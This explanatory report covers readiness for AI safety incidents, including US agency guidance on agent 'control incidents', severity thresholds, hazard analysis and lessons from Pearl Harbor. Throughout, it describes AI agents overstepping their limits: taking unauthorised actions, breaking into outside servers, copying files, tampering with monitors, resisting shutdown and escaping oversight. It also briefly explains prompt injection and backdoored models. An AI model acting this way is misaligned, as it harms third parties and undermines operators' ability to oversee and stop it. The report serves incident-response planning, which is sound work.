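# Preparedness for AI Safety Incidents: Measuring Readiness and Shared Understanding of the Threat

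## What it means to be ready for an AI safety incident

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or someone's misuse of the system, causes serious harm or directly threatens it. Examples include a criminal using a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, and a program that a bank uses to reconcile accounts sending large payments out of them without being asked to. Readiness for such an event is the ability to carry out a stated response, to a stated standard, within a stated time. The time limit matters because a company that needs two days to shut down a misbehaving system is ready for harm that builds over a month but not for harm that takes an hour. Nobody can check a company's claim to be ready unless the company specifies the response, the standard and the time.

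Armed forces, emergency managers and public-health bodies have had to check such claims for much longer than AI companies have. For AI the matter became pressing in 2026. Between July and October four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their AI systems took unauthorised actions during training or testing, and about half of these reached somebody outside the company, by the count of a security executive writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

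### Incidents, near-misses and control incidents

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian cyber-defence agency. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. An agent here is an AI model with software that gives it tools, so that it can run code, send messages or make purchases in pursuit of a goal. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". According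 to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the new term covers the same technologies, so what the agencies call an "SI control incident" is an AI control incident.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or maintain human oversight of it. The rules may be implicit. An agent that emails strangers can have overstepped even if the operator never wrote "do not email strangers." The incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies do not specify how significant an action has to be, and they list severity scores as future work.

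A near-miss is an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Suppose an engineer discovers that a supposedly sealed test environment has had an open connection to the internet for a week, and that no agent used it. The company has learned of the gap without suffering a control incident.

Control incidents and AI safety incidents only partly overlap. If an agent gets past its limits inside a sealed test machine, does nothing of consequence and stops, that is a control incident but hardly a safety incident, because it threatened no serious harm. A criminal who uses a chatbot in a way that threatens serious harm causes a safety incident, but not a control incident, because the chatbot did what its user told it to.

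Somebody also has to decide that an incident is under way. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the NIST manual on which the October guidance builds, defines an "event" as any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. In computer security, it often takes further analysis to tell whether an adverse event is an incident. An organisation can therefore notice something odd and still fail to recognise it as an incident.

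### The AI system as source and as target

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break laws or security policies. The agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. An event can be both. For example, if a developer's agent breaks into another firm's server without being asked to, the developer has a control incident and the other firm has a cybersecurity incident. A control incident can also fall entirely outside computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes payments.

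The most important word is "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys them. The agencies count the resulting action as instructed, even though the operator never wanted it, because an adversary directed it. They also count the actions of a backdoored model, which somebody has tampered with so that it misbehaves on cue, as instructed. The National Law Review describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

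Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a draft of this distinction five months earlier, at a NIST workshop in May. In *AI Incident Management*, they separated incidents in which AI is the object of an attack from those in which it is the subject, through misuse or malfunction. They classed prompt injection as an attack, along with model theft and the poisoning of training data. The October definition of a control incident is narrower than their "subject" category because it excludes misuse as well as attacks, covering only what an agent does without anyone's instruction.

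Separating prompt injections from uninstructed actions is useful because they call for different responses. Responders to a prompt injection can look for an attacker and close the channel that carried the commands. When an agent acts without instruction, there may be no attacker, and the cause may lie in the model or its training, in which case every other copy of that model is suspect. This would explain why the agencies advise developers to investigate and pause similar agents, and to design recovery during training so that it does not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident.

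Writing in TechRadar, an executive who co-founded the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. For a firm whose server an agent has entered, he has a point, since it is an intrusion either way. But the exclusion does less damage than he suggests, because prompt injection remains a cybersecurity incident and the older guidance still applies to it. A harder problem is that responders may not know whether a planted command caused the agent's actions until they have read its records. They can therefore use the distinction to guide the repair, but not to decide whether to respond. An assessor who tests readiness only for control incidents is testing for a category that nobody can reliably recognise in the first hour.

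### Prevention and readiness

A cook prevents a kitchen fire by not leaving hot oil on the stove. The household is ready for a fire if the smoke alarm works, somebody can smother the pan within a minute, everyone knows the way out, and somebody calls the fire brigade. A careful cook with a dead battery in the smoke alarm is good at preventing fires but isn't ready for one, and the household could go twenty years without a fire and never find this out.

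Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI developers' published safety policies concentrate on testing models for dangerous abilities, setting conditions for release and limiting use, but neglect what several organisations would have to do together after those measures failed. Mengesha adds that even prevention that is about 99 per cent reliable is unlikely to guarantee full containment. If a safeguard works on 99 occasions in 100, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 occasions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Developers run their agents far more often than that, although the occasions are surely not independent and most failures would be harmless. Nelson and colleagues similarly call another incident "inevitable" in ordinary computer security.

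Mengesha grants that prevention still comes first where the stakes are existential. He asks where additional effort would do the most good, and does not argue for giving prevention less. He attributes the neglect of preparedness to economic incentives, because everyone shares the benefits of a good collective response while the costs fall on whoever pays for standby staff or slows a release. If he is right, even developers who sincerely want more readiness will have too little of it.

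Prevention and readiness are hard to separate in practice. A strict limit on which websites an agent can reach may prevent an incident, and if it doesn't, it still narrows what responders have to search. To judge whether a measure contributes to readiness, an assessor can ask whether it would help after something had gone wrong.

### The five stages and the parties

The agencies divide incident management into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report) and spread ten key practices across them. In a hypothetical incident, a developer hires an outside evaluator to test an agent on machines the evaluator rents from a cloud company. During the test, the agent starts logging in to a stranger's server without being asked to.

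The developer and the evaluator *prepare* by restricting what the agent can reach, agreeing on what would count as an incident, and rehearsing the shutdown. They *detect* the incident when a monitor flags the strange connections and a person or an automatic rule judges them to be serious. This assumes that the agent could not tamper with the monitor. They *respond* by stopping the agent, pausing others like it, and preserving the logs before anyone wipes the machines. They *recover* by repairing the controls and, before restarting, checking that the repaired controls would have caught the agent, perhaps by replaying the recorded run. They also *report* the incident to the owner of the server, to the government, and to the public where the law or good sense requires it.

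The order is for convenience. Reporting starts long before recovery ends, because the server's owner needs to know while the intruder may still have access. NIST's previous manual presented incident response as a cycle of separate phases, with the lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were rare and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so lessons left until the end come too late. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* also reports a warning from participants in the May workshop that AI agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. In that case, part of the response has to be automatic, and people have to decide on it in advance.

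Five parties appear in the invented case, and each has information or powers that the others lack. The developer has the model and knows its history. The outside evaluator controls the test environment and may be the only one watching at the time. The cloud host can cut off the machines, and it may notice trouble before any customer does because it can compare activity across all its customers. Its contract determines whether it may act on what it notices, and Nelson and colleagues advise that the contract specify who has authority to do what. The affected third party, here the server's owner, has its own logs, which the agent did not write, but it has no access to the agent and may not know that the test took place. Government can warn others and, where the law allows, compel disclosure.

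The slides of NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the same workshop, distinguish information sharing, which is a continuous exchange of safety-relevant knowledge in several directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated government body. A developer may share information regularly and still not know whom to notify of an incident outside working hours. No single party, including a well-prepared developer, can make up for poor preparation by the others, because, as Mengesha observes, none of them has authority over the whole arrangement.

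### What counts as evidence

A plan is the easiest thing to request from any of these parties. Plans are worth having, but an assessor learns much more from finding that a party has no plan than from finding that it has one. *A Planning Pandemic* (Glock, 2022) examined the American response to COVID-19, after which many commentators had called for more planning. It found little evidence that a lack of plans had caused the failures, and government plans had in fact proliferated. It is a working paper that argues against mandatory planning, and one pandemic cannot show that plans are useless. But the COVID-19 response does show that a country can have many plans and still respond badly.

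A plan may be inadequate because it was written to meet a requirement. A speaker at the EM Forum (2013), an emergency-management discussion series, had assessed plans for the US National Plan Review. He said that people write plans to satisfy a standard or the terms of a grant, and that nobody really asked him whether a plan would work, only whether it met the standard. A plan may also rest on false beliefs about how people behave in a disaster. Auf der Heide points out in *The Importance of Evidence-Based Disaster Planning* that some common planning assumptions contradict what field researchers have observed. Finally, a plan that was once sound may become outdated as the organisation changes. Robert Saul, who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, said in the workshop programme published by NIST (2026) that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they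 are revising their incident response plans to account for them.

An assessor therefore needs evidence from inspections, exercises, real incidents and staff surveys as well as documents. Public health has a working model for combining most of these. The International Health Regulations legally require 196 states to maintain basic capacities for detecting and responding to outbreaks, and for years the states graded themselves. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a review committee recommended that they stop relying on self-evaluation alone. The World Health Organization (WHO) now combines a compulsory annual self-report with three voluntary components: evaluation by outside experts, simulation exercises, and after-action reviews, in which the people who handled a real event examine what they did. Copper, Mayigane and colleagues (2020) note in *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*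 that only the exercises and reviews can assess whether a country's response functions. A self-report or an inspection can establish that a laboratory exists and has staff, but not that a sample would reach it in time.

A live test can uncover such differences. CISA sent a red team, testers who act as attackers, to two critical infrastructure operators that had requested the exercise. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that at one operator, the testers broke into several workstations, widened their access and moved on to further systems, and the security staff never flagged them. At the other, the staff caught and isolated the first attempt. Bennet does not describe either operator's written plans, so the case cannot prove that those plans would have misled an assessor. But an operator that has never noticed an intruder might easily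 mistake that for a sign of good security.

Real incidents test readiness more convincingly than exercises because nobody staged them, but they can't be scheduled. Copper and colleagues examined reports from 42 after-action reviews and 56 exercises that WHO supported between 2016 and 2019. Between them, the exercises tested all 13 capacities that the regulations require. The reviews covered ten, missing chemical events, radiation emergencies and food safety. The median review also took place 125 days after the event ended, long enough for memories to fade and some of the people involved to leave. Most of the exercises were tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a response without carrying it out, so they also leave a good deal untested.

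Staff surveys can show whether the people who would have to act together would recognise the same event as an incident, whether they know who decides to shut a system down, and whether they expect to do their part. Other measures of readiness mostly miss this. The answers report beliefs and intentions, so they are weaker evidence than conduct, but an assessor can collect them from everyone, including night-shift staff who have never been included in an exercise.

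## Setting the aim and the level of readiness

Before an assessor can use any of this evidence, the organisation must decide what its responders should achieve, in which events, and how fast. A hypothetical organisation might decide that when an agent contacts a machine outside its permitted list, the duty engineer should stop the agent and every copy working on the same task within 15 minutes, keep the logs, and tell the machine's owner within an hour.

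### The case for a clear aim

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who died in 1831, argued in Book VIII of *On War* that nobody in his senses ought to start a war without first being clear about what he means to achieve by it and how he means to conduct it. The first is the war's political purpose and the second its military objective. Together they determine how much effort the war needs and influence even small operational choices. A government that wants a province back needs a different campaign from one that wants to overthrow its enemy.

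The first of the British armed forces' ten principles of war is "selection and maintenance of the aim", which British doctrine writers call the master principle. It means choosing a single, unambiguous aim and testing each later action against it. For example, a commander who has orders to hold a bridge and sees a chance to take a nearby village should ask whether taking the village would help to hold the bridge.

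Clausewitz's distinction between purpose and objective applies quite directly to AI. Suppose a developer's purpose is to protect other people's computers from its agents, and its objective in a given incident is to cut one agent's network connection within ten minutes. An engineer who knows only the objective may cut the connection and stop there, while one who also knows the purpose will check whether a second copy of the agent is still running somewhere.

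### Coalitions, and aims that move

Clausewitz and the British doctrine writers argued from experience and did not measure whether clear aims produce better results. There are at least two reasons to doubt that clear aims always do.

Coalitions often hold together because their aims are vague. In November 1990 the UN Security Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area. Governments that agreed about Kuwait did not agree about whether to bring down Saddam Hussein, and the looser wording about peace and security let them postpone the argument. George H. W. Bush, the US president at the time, later wrote with his adviser Brent Scowcroft that invading Iraq would have broken up the coalition. If the allies had insisted on settling Saddam's future beforehand, they might never have formed the coalition.

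A developer, its cloud host, an outside evaluator and a government agency could all sign a promise to "contain AI incidents responsibly", but they might refuse if the text said that the host may cut off the developer's paying customers without asking. If they sign the vague version, the engineer on duty will have to settle the disagreement during an incident. Charles Lindblom observed in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that people who cannot agree on goals can often agree on a particular course of action. The host wants to protect its other customers and the developer wants to save its training run, yet both could accept that the host blocks outgoing traffic when a named alarm sounds. The parties can therefore leave the purpose vague if they specify the actions of the first hour precisely.

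The other reason for doubt is that aims have to change when new facts arrive. Clausewitz concedes in Book I that the political aim is no tyrant, and that events may alter the original purpose of a war entirely. In Korea in 1950, the UN forces set out to repel an invasion, tried to unify the country once they were winning, and settled for something close to the old border after China intervened. Giving up on unification was a sensible response to a new fact. The earlier decision to pursue it is a better argument for maintaining the aim, since battlefield success had tempted the allies into a much larger war.

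Responders to an AI incident will face both kinds of change. They may first believe that an agent has misused one test server, then learn an hour later that it has copied files to another company's machines. A plan can allow for this by naming the person who may change the aim and requiring them to record each change and the reason for it. Without that record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the responders adapted to new information or drifted from the aim.

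### Ready for when, for what, and with what

In *Military Readiness* (1995), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that claims about readiness mean little unless they specify when one must be ready, for what, and with what forces.

Betts proposed that a country is ready if C ≤ W, where C is the time it takes to turn its potential strength into the strength it needs, and W is the time between deciding to do so and the start of the war. By this test, a small army with years until war may be ready when a large army with only a week is not. Because W starts at the decision rather than at the first warning, a government that ignores a warning for six months shortens W by six months.

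When an agent starts breaking into a stranger's server, W is close to zero, and the responders can use only what they already have. A developer that expects a much more capable model in nine months has more time, but if it needs twelve months to recruit and train the staff to handle that model, it is already three months late.

Readiness should be defined for a specific threat because capacities do not transfer well between threats. An army trained for tank battles may be poor at fighting guerrillas. A team that can stop a misbehaving agent within minutes may not know what to do when it learns that a user has obtained instructions for making a pathogen, since stopping the model does not take the instructions back.

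Betts separates operational readiness, meaning how soon and how well existing units can fight, from structural readiness, meaning how soon the country can have enough units of the right kind. A developer with one superb engineer on call has good operational readiness. If forty agents misbehave at once, or the incident lasts four days, the response will also depend on the developer's structural readiness, meaning how soon it can have enough people with the right skills.

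These two kinds of readiness compete for money. A government that spends more on fuel, training hours and spare parts to keep today's units at their peak has less to spend on additional units or better weapons for later. Equipment bought early also ages. Italy re-equipped its air force in the 1930s and entered the Second World War with many outdated aircraft.

A hypothetical ten-person response team faces the same trade-off. Keeping one seat filled round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave. Filling two seats leaves 1.6 people to build an automatic shutdown that might make the second seat unnecessary, while filling one leaves 5.8. Filling two is better if the dangerous model arrives next week, but filling one is probably better if it arrives next year.

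This choice would be easier with a known date to prepare for, but there may not be one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability". In that state, AI systems have, or could get, enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control if triggered. Preparedness would then mean preventing that trigger indefinitely. The report is openly theoretical and estimates no probabilities. If it is right, a developer cannot plan for one peak of effort and then relax. It would do better to maintain a minimum response at all times and reserve some staff time for building next year's capacity, so that alarms do not use up that time.

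### When aims compete

Even a team that knows its purpose will have several aims at once during an incident. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance advises operators to have shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that fail or have been tampered with. It also advises them to preserve test environments and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as far as an investigation needs them, and to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

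Each of these is sensible alone, but they can conflict. Cutting the power erases a machine's working memory, which may hold the only record of what the agent was doing, but leaving the machine on to copy that memory gives the agent more time. Stopping every copy of a model may also stop a service a hospital depends on. Announcing an incident early may reveal a weakness before anyone has repaired it, but people can't protect themselves if the announcement comes too late.

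Some of the conflict between stopping the system and keeping services running comes from not knowing how far an incident has spread. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations which fail to grasp the scope of an AI incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Its incident response framework therefore evaluates whether an organisation can observe its AI system's behaviour and contain the system. With good logs, a developer can stop one agent instead of having to stop everything.

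Suppose a plan ranks the remaining aims in this order: protect life, including the services that lives depend on; stop the agent from affecting anything else; preserve evidence; keep ordinary services running. Engineers who followed this ranking strictly would destroy all the evidence to stop the agent one second sooner. A usable plan therefore has to specify how much of a higher aim responders may give up for a lower one. It could allow them two minutes to copy the agent's memory, provided they have already cut the network. Cutting the network first removes most of the conflict, because the agent can no longer reach outsiders and its memory survives. The plan would need an exception for an agent that directly controls machinery, in which case engineers should cut the power immediately.

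For essential services, the developer can settle most of the argument beforehand by listing the customers who cannot go without the model, what each would use instead, and how long the switch would take. If a hospital can return to paper records in 20 minutes, the duty officer knows how much an immediate shutdown would disrupt it. Informing the public seldom competes for the same staff, since a press officer can write while engineers work. The difficulty is deciding what to include. A plan can call for immediately releasing any warning that people can act on, while withholding the technical details of an open weakness until it is repaired.

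### Choosing the events

A developer cannot rehearse everything, so it needs a small set of scenarios. Wasil, Smith and colleagues made an early attempt at such a set in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an outside assessment of the US federal government's readiness. For each threat, they wrote a scenario, asked how the government would detect the threat and respond to it, and looked for gaps. The scenarios had to be plausible but did not have to be likely.

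Their first scenario is a loss of control. Under competitive pressure, a developer hands much of its research to a new model that seems to be speeding the work up tenfold, and the model becomes too capable for the company to oversee. The detail that matters most for readiness is that some alarmed employees do not know whom in government to contact, or when anyone would take them seriously. An assessor can check for that gap today by asking employees for the contact's name and phone number.

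In another scenario, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the aim has to shift from containment to warning others and limiting what the thief can do. In the remaining scenario, users get round the safeguards of a public model to develop biological weapons. The scenarios are usefully varied because only the loss of control is a control incident, while the theft is a cybersecurity incident and the weapons case is misuse. But they are all national emergencies, and a developer that had planned only for these would have had no suitable plan for most of the roughly 30 cases that companies disclosed in 2026.

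Slides that NIST showed at its May workshop give examples of the smaller events: a state that runs cyber operations through several accounts with one AI provider, failures in critical infrastructure, and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions or self-harm. The chatbot case would test a developer in an unusual way, because there may be no single alarming action for a monitor to catch, and the developer may first learn of the problem from a letter by the user's relative.

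Scenarios that people imagine tend to resemble whatever they are already worried about. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) instead derives scenarios by applying three hazard analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic developer that uses a coding agent in-house. One method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with losses, the outcomes that the organisation regards as unacceptable. The paper lists six, including the loss of human control over the company's own infrastructure or code. The next step is to list hazards, the states that would lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. One of the paper's eight hazards is that safeguards do not match what the model can do. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities.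 A further "if-then" constraint specifies what must happen if the hazard arises anyway.

The analyst then takes each action that controls the system and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA's handbook recognises four ways: nobody takes the action, somebody takes it in the wrong circumstances, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. For the action "pause the agent", an analyst might derive these cases:

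- Two engineers each think that the other has the authority to pause the agent, so neither does.
- An engineer pauses an agent that is running a hospital's alerts.
- The pause comes after the agent has finished copying files to an outside server.
- A manager lifts the pause before anyone has repaired the controls.

All four are worth rehearsing, and none depends on a guess about how clever the model is.

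Another of the three methods looks for hazards that build up through ordinary variation at work, without any single failure. For example, reviewers may approve an agent's code a little faster each month until they are hardly reading it. This kind of crisis has no obvious start, so people may dispute when it began. The plan therefore needs a measurable threshold, such as a minimum share of changes that a person has read in full.

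Hazard analysis does not show which scenarios are most likely. Carlucci and colleagues considered assigning probabilities to loss of control but decided against it because no catastrophic case has occurred, there is no established way to divide such an event into steps, and tests of what models are inclined to do remain immature. They also acknowledge that other analysts would have identified different hazards from the same material. A developer could have two teams work separately and compare their lists. It can then discard scenarios that call for the same response as another, and those that its system could not cause. To identify scenarios the system could not cause, Stix and colleagues suggest asking where the system works, what it can reach, and what it is authorised to do. If an agent cannot make payments, its developer can skip the payment scenario.

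### Degrees of loss of control

The same report divides loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). After placing 12 scenarios from the research literature on these two axes, Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that US authorities use for a national-level event.
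- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They say that the boundaries are not exact, but the disagreement they found over definitions is still a practical problem. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control to include any AI system that deviates from its operators' rules. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. An emergency plan that used the bill's definition would start with every minor control incident, and people would learn to ignore it. A plan that used the Singapore definition might start too late to do much. If loss of control means that regaining control is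 very costly or impossible, a deviation is not a mild form of it, though loss of control may well begin with one.

Persistence is probably the more useful axis for a responder, because it indicates which tools still work. A fairly harmless agent that has survived two attempts to stop it deserves more alarm than a destructive one that stopped at the first. In a strict loss of control, nobody can carry out a response, so the only way to prepare is to catch the problem earlier.

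### A severity scale with four levels

A severity scale turns these judgements into instructions. Each level needs an activation threshold, the stated condition at which that part of the plan takes effect. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The three US agencies have since called for severity scoring, as the National Law Review notes, but they leave the scores to future work.

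US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a US government tool, is a precedent from computer security. The user picks an option in each of several categories and receives a score. US-CERT advises organisations to adapt the options and values to their own needs, and warns that blank categories count as zero, so the score is inaccurate until the user has completed them all. In the first hour of an AI incident, responders will have to leave many categories blank, and a scale built this way would give the incident a lower score because of what they don't yet know. A scale for AI agents should instead raise the level when staff cannot rule something out.

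This scale is for a hypothetical developer that trains and tests agents. The times are illustrative, and each clock starts when staff or a monitor first detects evidence that the threshold condition is met.

| Level | Activation threshold | Response and time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | A monitor fails, or staff find a gap in the controls that no agent has used | Restore the monitor, close the gap or pause the agents concerned within 30 minutes | Duty engineer |
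| 2. Internal incident | An agent takes a significant uninstructed action | Stop the agent and all copies on the same task within 15 minutes; save memory and logs | Duty engineer |
| 3. External incident | The action reaches somebody outside, or staff cannot rule this out within 10 minutes of the alarm | Cut outside network access for every agent running the same model within 10 minutes; tell the affected party within 1 hour and the government contact within 4 | Incident lead, or the duty engineer if the lead does not answer |
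| 4. Emergency | Serious harm to people or an essential service is under way or imminent, or an attempt to stop the agent fails | The cloud host isolates the machines within 5 minutes; call the authorities within 15; warn the public within 1 hour if people can protect themselves | Anyone on duty may declare it |

Misuse would need its own thresholds. For example, credible evidence that a user is getting help with a biological weapon would belong at Level 4, but the response would be to close accounts and call the authorities.

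Suppose an agent starts trying to log in to an unfamiliar server at 02:10, and a monitor raises the alarm at 02:14. This is a Level 2 incident, and the duty engineer has until 02:29 to stop the agent. At 02:24 she still cannot tell who owns the server, so the incident moves to Level 3. She has until 02:34 to cut outside access for every agent running the same model, and the company has until 03:24 to find and tell the owner. If her stop command fails at 02:29, the incident moves to Level 4 and the cloud host has to isolate the machines by 02:34.

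The engineer could meet every limit and still leave the agent running for 19 minutes, enough for 1,140 login attempts at one a second. Carlucci and colleagues question a 30-minute monitoring delay in developers' published arrangements, given how fast agents act. With that delay, the alarm would sound at 02:40, the engineer could take until 02:55, and the agent would make 2,700 attempts. She would have met her limit in both cases, because it is measured from when somebody notices the problem.

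It is therefore safer to set the target response time by working backwards from the harm. If detection takes D minutes, judgement J and stopping S, the response is fast enough only if D + J + S is less than H, the number of minutes until serious harm. Suppose a bank cannot recover a payment ten minutes after its agent sends it. If detection takes six minutes and judgement five, the payment is already unrecoverable before anyone tries to stop the agent. Drilling the engineer would not help much. The bank has to detect the problem faster, delay payments, or let an automatic rule stop the agent and have a person review the decision afterwards.

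Thresholds can also be too low. If a developer runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it gets ten false alarms a day. If each one went straight to Level 3, every agent would be cut off ten times a day, and the staff would soon find a way round the rule. The ten minutes allowed for checking are meant to prevent this. Level 4 allows no time for checking, because waiting to be sure could do more harm than a false alarm.

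Developers may leave the last column of the table blank most often. Carlucci and colleagues examined published safety frameworks together with current law and found four tasks with no named person or body responsible for them. Two of them were the authority to pause or restrict a system and the reporting of incidents, on which every level above the first depends. They also found someone with the authority to widen a model's use but no counterpart with the authority to narrow it. They acknowledge that companies may have made these appointments privately. Responsibilities are even less settled across organisations. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the things that still need clarifying.

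Somebody must also have authority to lower the level, and the conditions for lowering it should be stricter than for raising it. A duty engineer can raise it on suspicion. The Vanguard USA reports that before agents restart, the agencies want operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and want senior leaders to be satisfied with the remaining risk.

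## Measuring whether people share an understanding of the threat

A severity scale only works if its users would place the same event at the same level. On 27 November 1941 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, warned Lieutenant General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, that hostile action by Japan was possible at any moment, and ordered him to report the measures he took. Short replied that he had alerted his department to prevent sabotage. According to a New York Review of Books review of two later histories, Marshall failed to tell him that he needed to do more. The exchange left Short preparing for sabotage, and ten days after the warning Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor, killing 2,403 Americans.

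### What people need to share

People who must respond together need a common vocabulary. Suppose a developer tells its cloud host that an agent is "contained", meaning that engineers have stopped it. If the host takes the word to mean that the machine is off the network, it may leave open a connection that another copy of the agent is using. Mengesha points to the nuclear industry, which classifies events on a standard scale so that organisations don't have to negotiate what words mean during a crisis.

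They also need the same picture of what is happening, such as which agents are running, what those agents have reached and who already knows. They need roughly compatible estimates of the danger and correct expectations of one another. If an engineer believes that the host will cut the connection without being asked, but the host is waiting for a request, the connection stays open.

People can agree on a response without agreeing on a forecast. Let p be the probability that an agent is about to do serious harm, L the loss that cutting its network access would prevent, and C the cost of cutting it. On average, cutting access pays if pL > C, or p > C/L. If cutting access costs $20,000 in lost work and would prevent a loss of $1 million, the threshold is 2 per cent. An engineer who puts the probability at 5 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 60 per cent should both cut access. Their forecasts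 would lead to different actions only if they fell on opposite sides of 2 per cent.

Two people may also both say 5 per cent and still disagree about what to do, because one of them puts the cost of the interruption at $100,000, which raises her threshold to 10 per cent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must either alert a decision-maker now or wait for more information, and the choice depends on preferences as well as on the signals. An assessor should therefore ask people what they would do and, separately, how likely they think the harm is. Their estimates can help explain a disagreement, but a difference in estimates is not itself a failure of readiness.

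### Signals, noise and hindsight

Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the best-known study of how an organisation can hold warnings and still miss the threat. American codebreakers could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages, and Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. A review released by the CIA quotes Wohlstetter's judgement that the United States had never had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. She argued that the attack came as a surprise because the relevant pieces of intelligence were spread across several government agencies and nobody at the centre put them together. Some were lost in the "noise" of many signals that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed other pieces, and secrecy kept some from people who could have used them.

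Figures in The New York Review of Books illustrate the noise. Between 1 August and 6 December 1941, the United States deciphered 59 Japanese ship-movement messages about the Philippines, 23 about the Panama Canal, and 20 about Pearl Harbor. An officer who went by the count would have expected an attack on the Philippines. Japan did attack the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor, but expecting that attack would not have helped the fleet in Hawaii.

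The main objection is that signals look clear only in hindsight. Wohlstetter recognised this, and wrote that before the event a signal is obscure and has conflicting meanings. *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments that tested the effect. Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Students who were first told which outcome had supposedly occurred gave it a probability 10.8 percentage points higher, on average, than students who were not told. In a further experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high.

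The result is less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment most relevant here, in which people tried to ignore what they knew. The precaution takes almost no effort in any case, so an assessor who uses past incidents as test material should stop each account at the moment of decision and leave in the irrelevant details that responders had to deal with at the time.

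The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects instead that the United States lacked the information it needed. No intercept mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, and the reviewer argues that predicting one would have required spies in Japanese offices, regular reconnaissance flights and much more codebreaking. On this view, the failure was in collecting intelligence, not analysing it. This seems right about predicting the time and place, but better collection would not have corrected two other mistakes. The reviewer faults Washington for not telling Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, that Japan had divided the harbour into five areas to report more precisely on his ships. And on the morning of the attack, radar operators detected the incoming aircraft, but their lieutenant told them not to worry.

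In an AI incident, organizations could fail to share what they have seen, and some evidence could go undetected. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator notices a strange connection, a cloud host sees unusual traffic, and a server's owner finds a hundred failed logins. Each has an innocent explanation that it would find much less convincing if it knew what the others had seen. But if nobody has logged what the AI agent did, all three could pool their information and still not know whether it had copied any files, and measuring their shared understanding would not reveal that either.

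### Classifying the same cases

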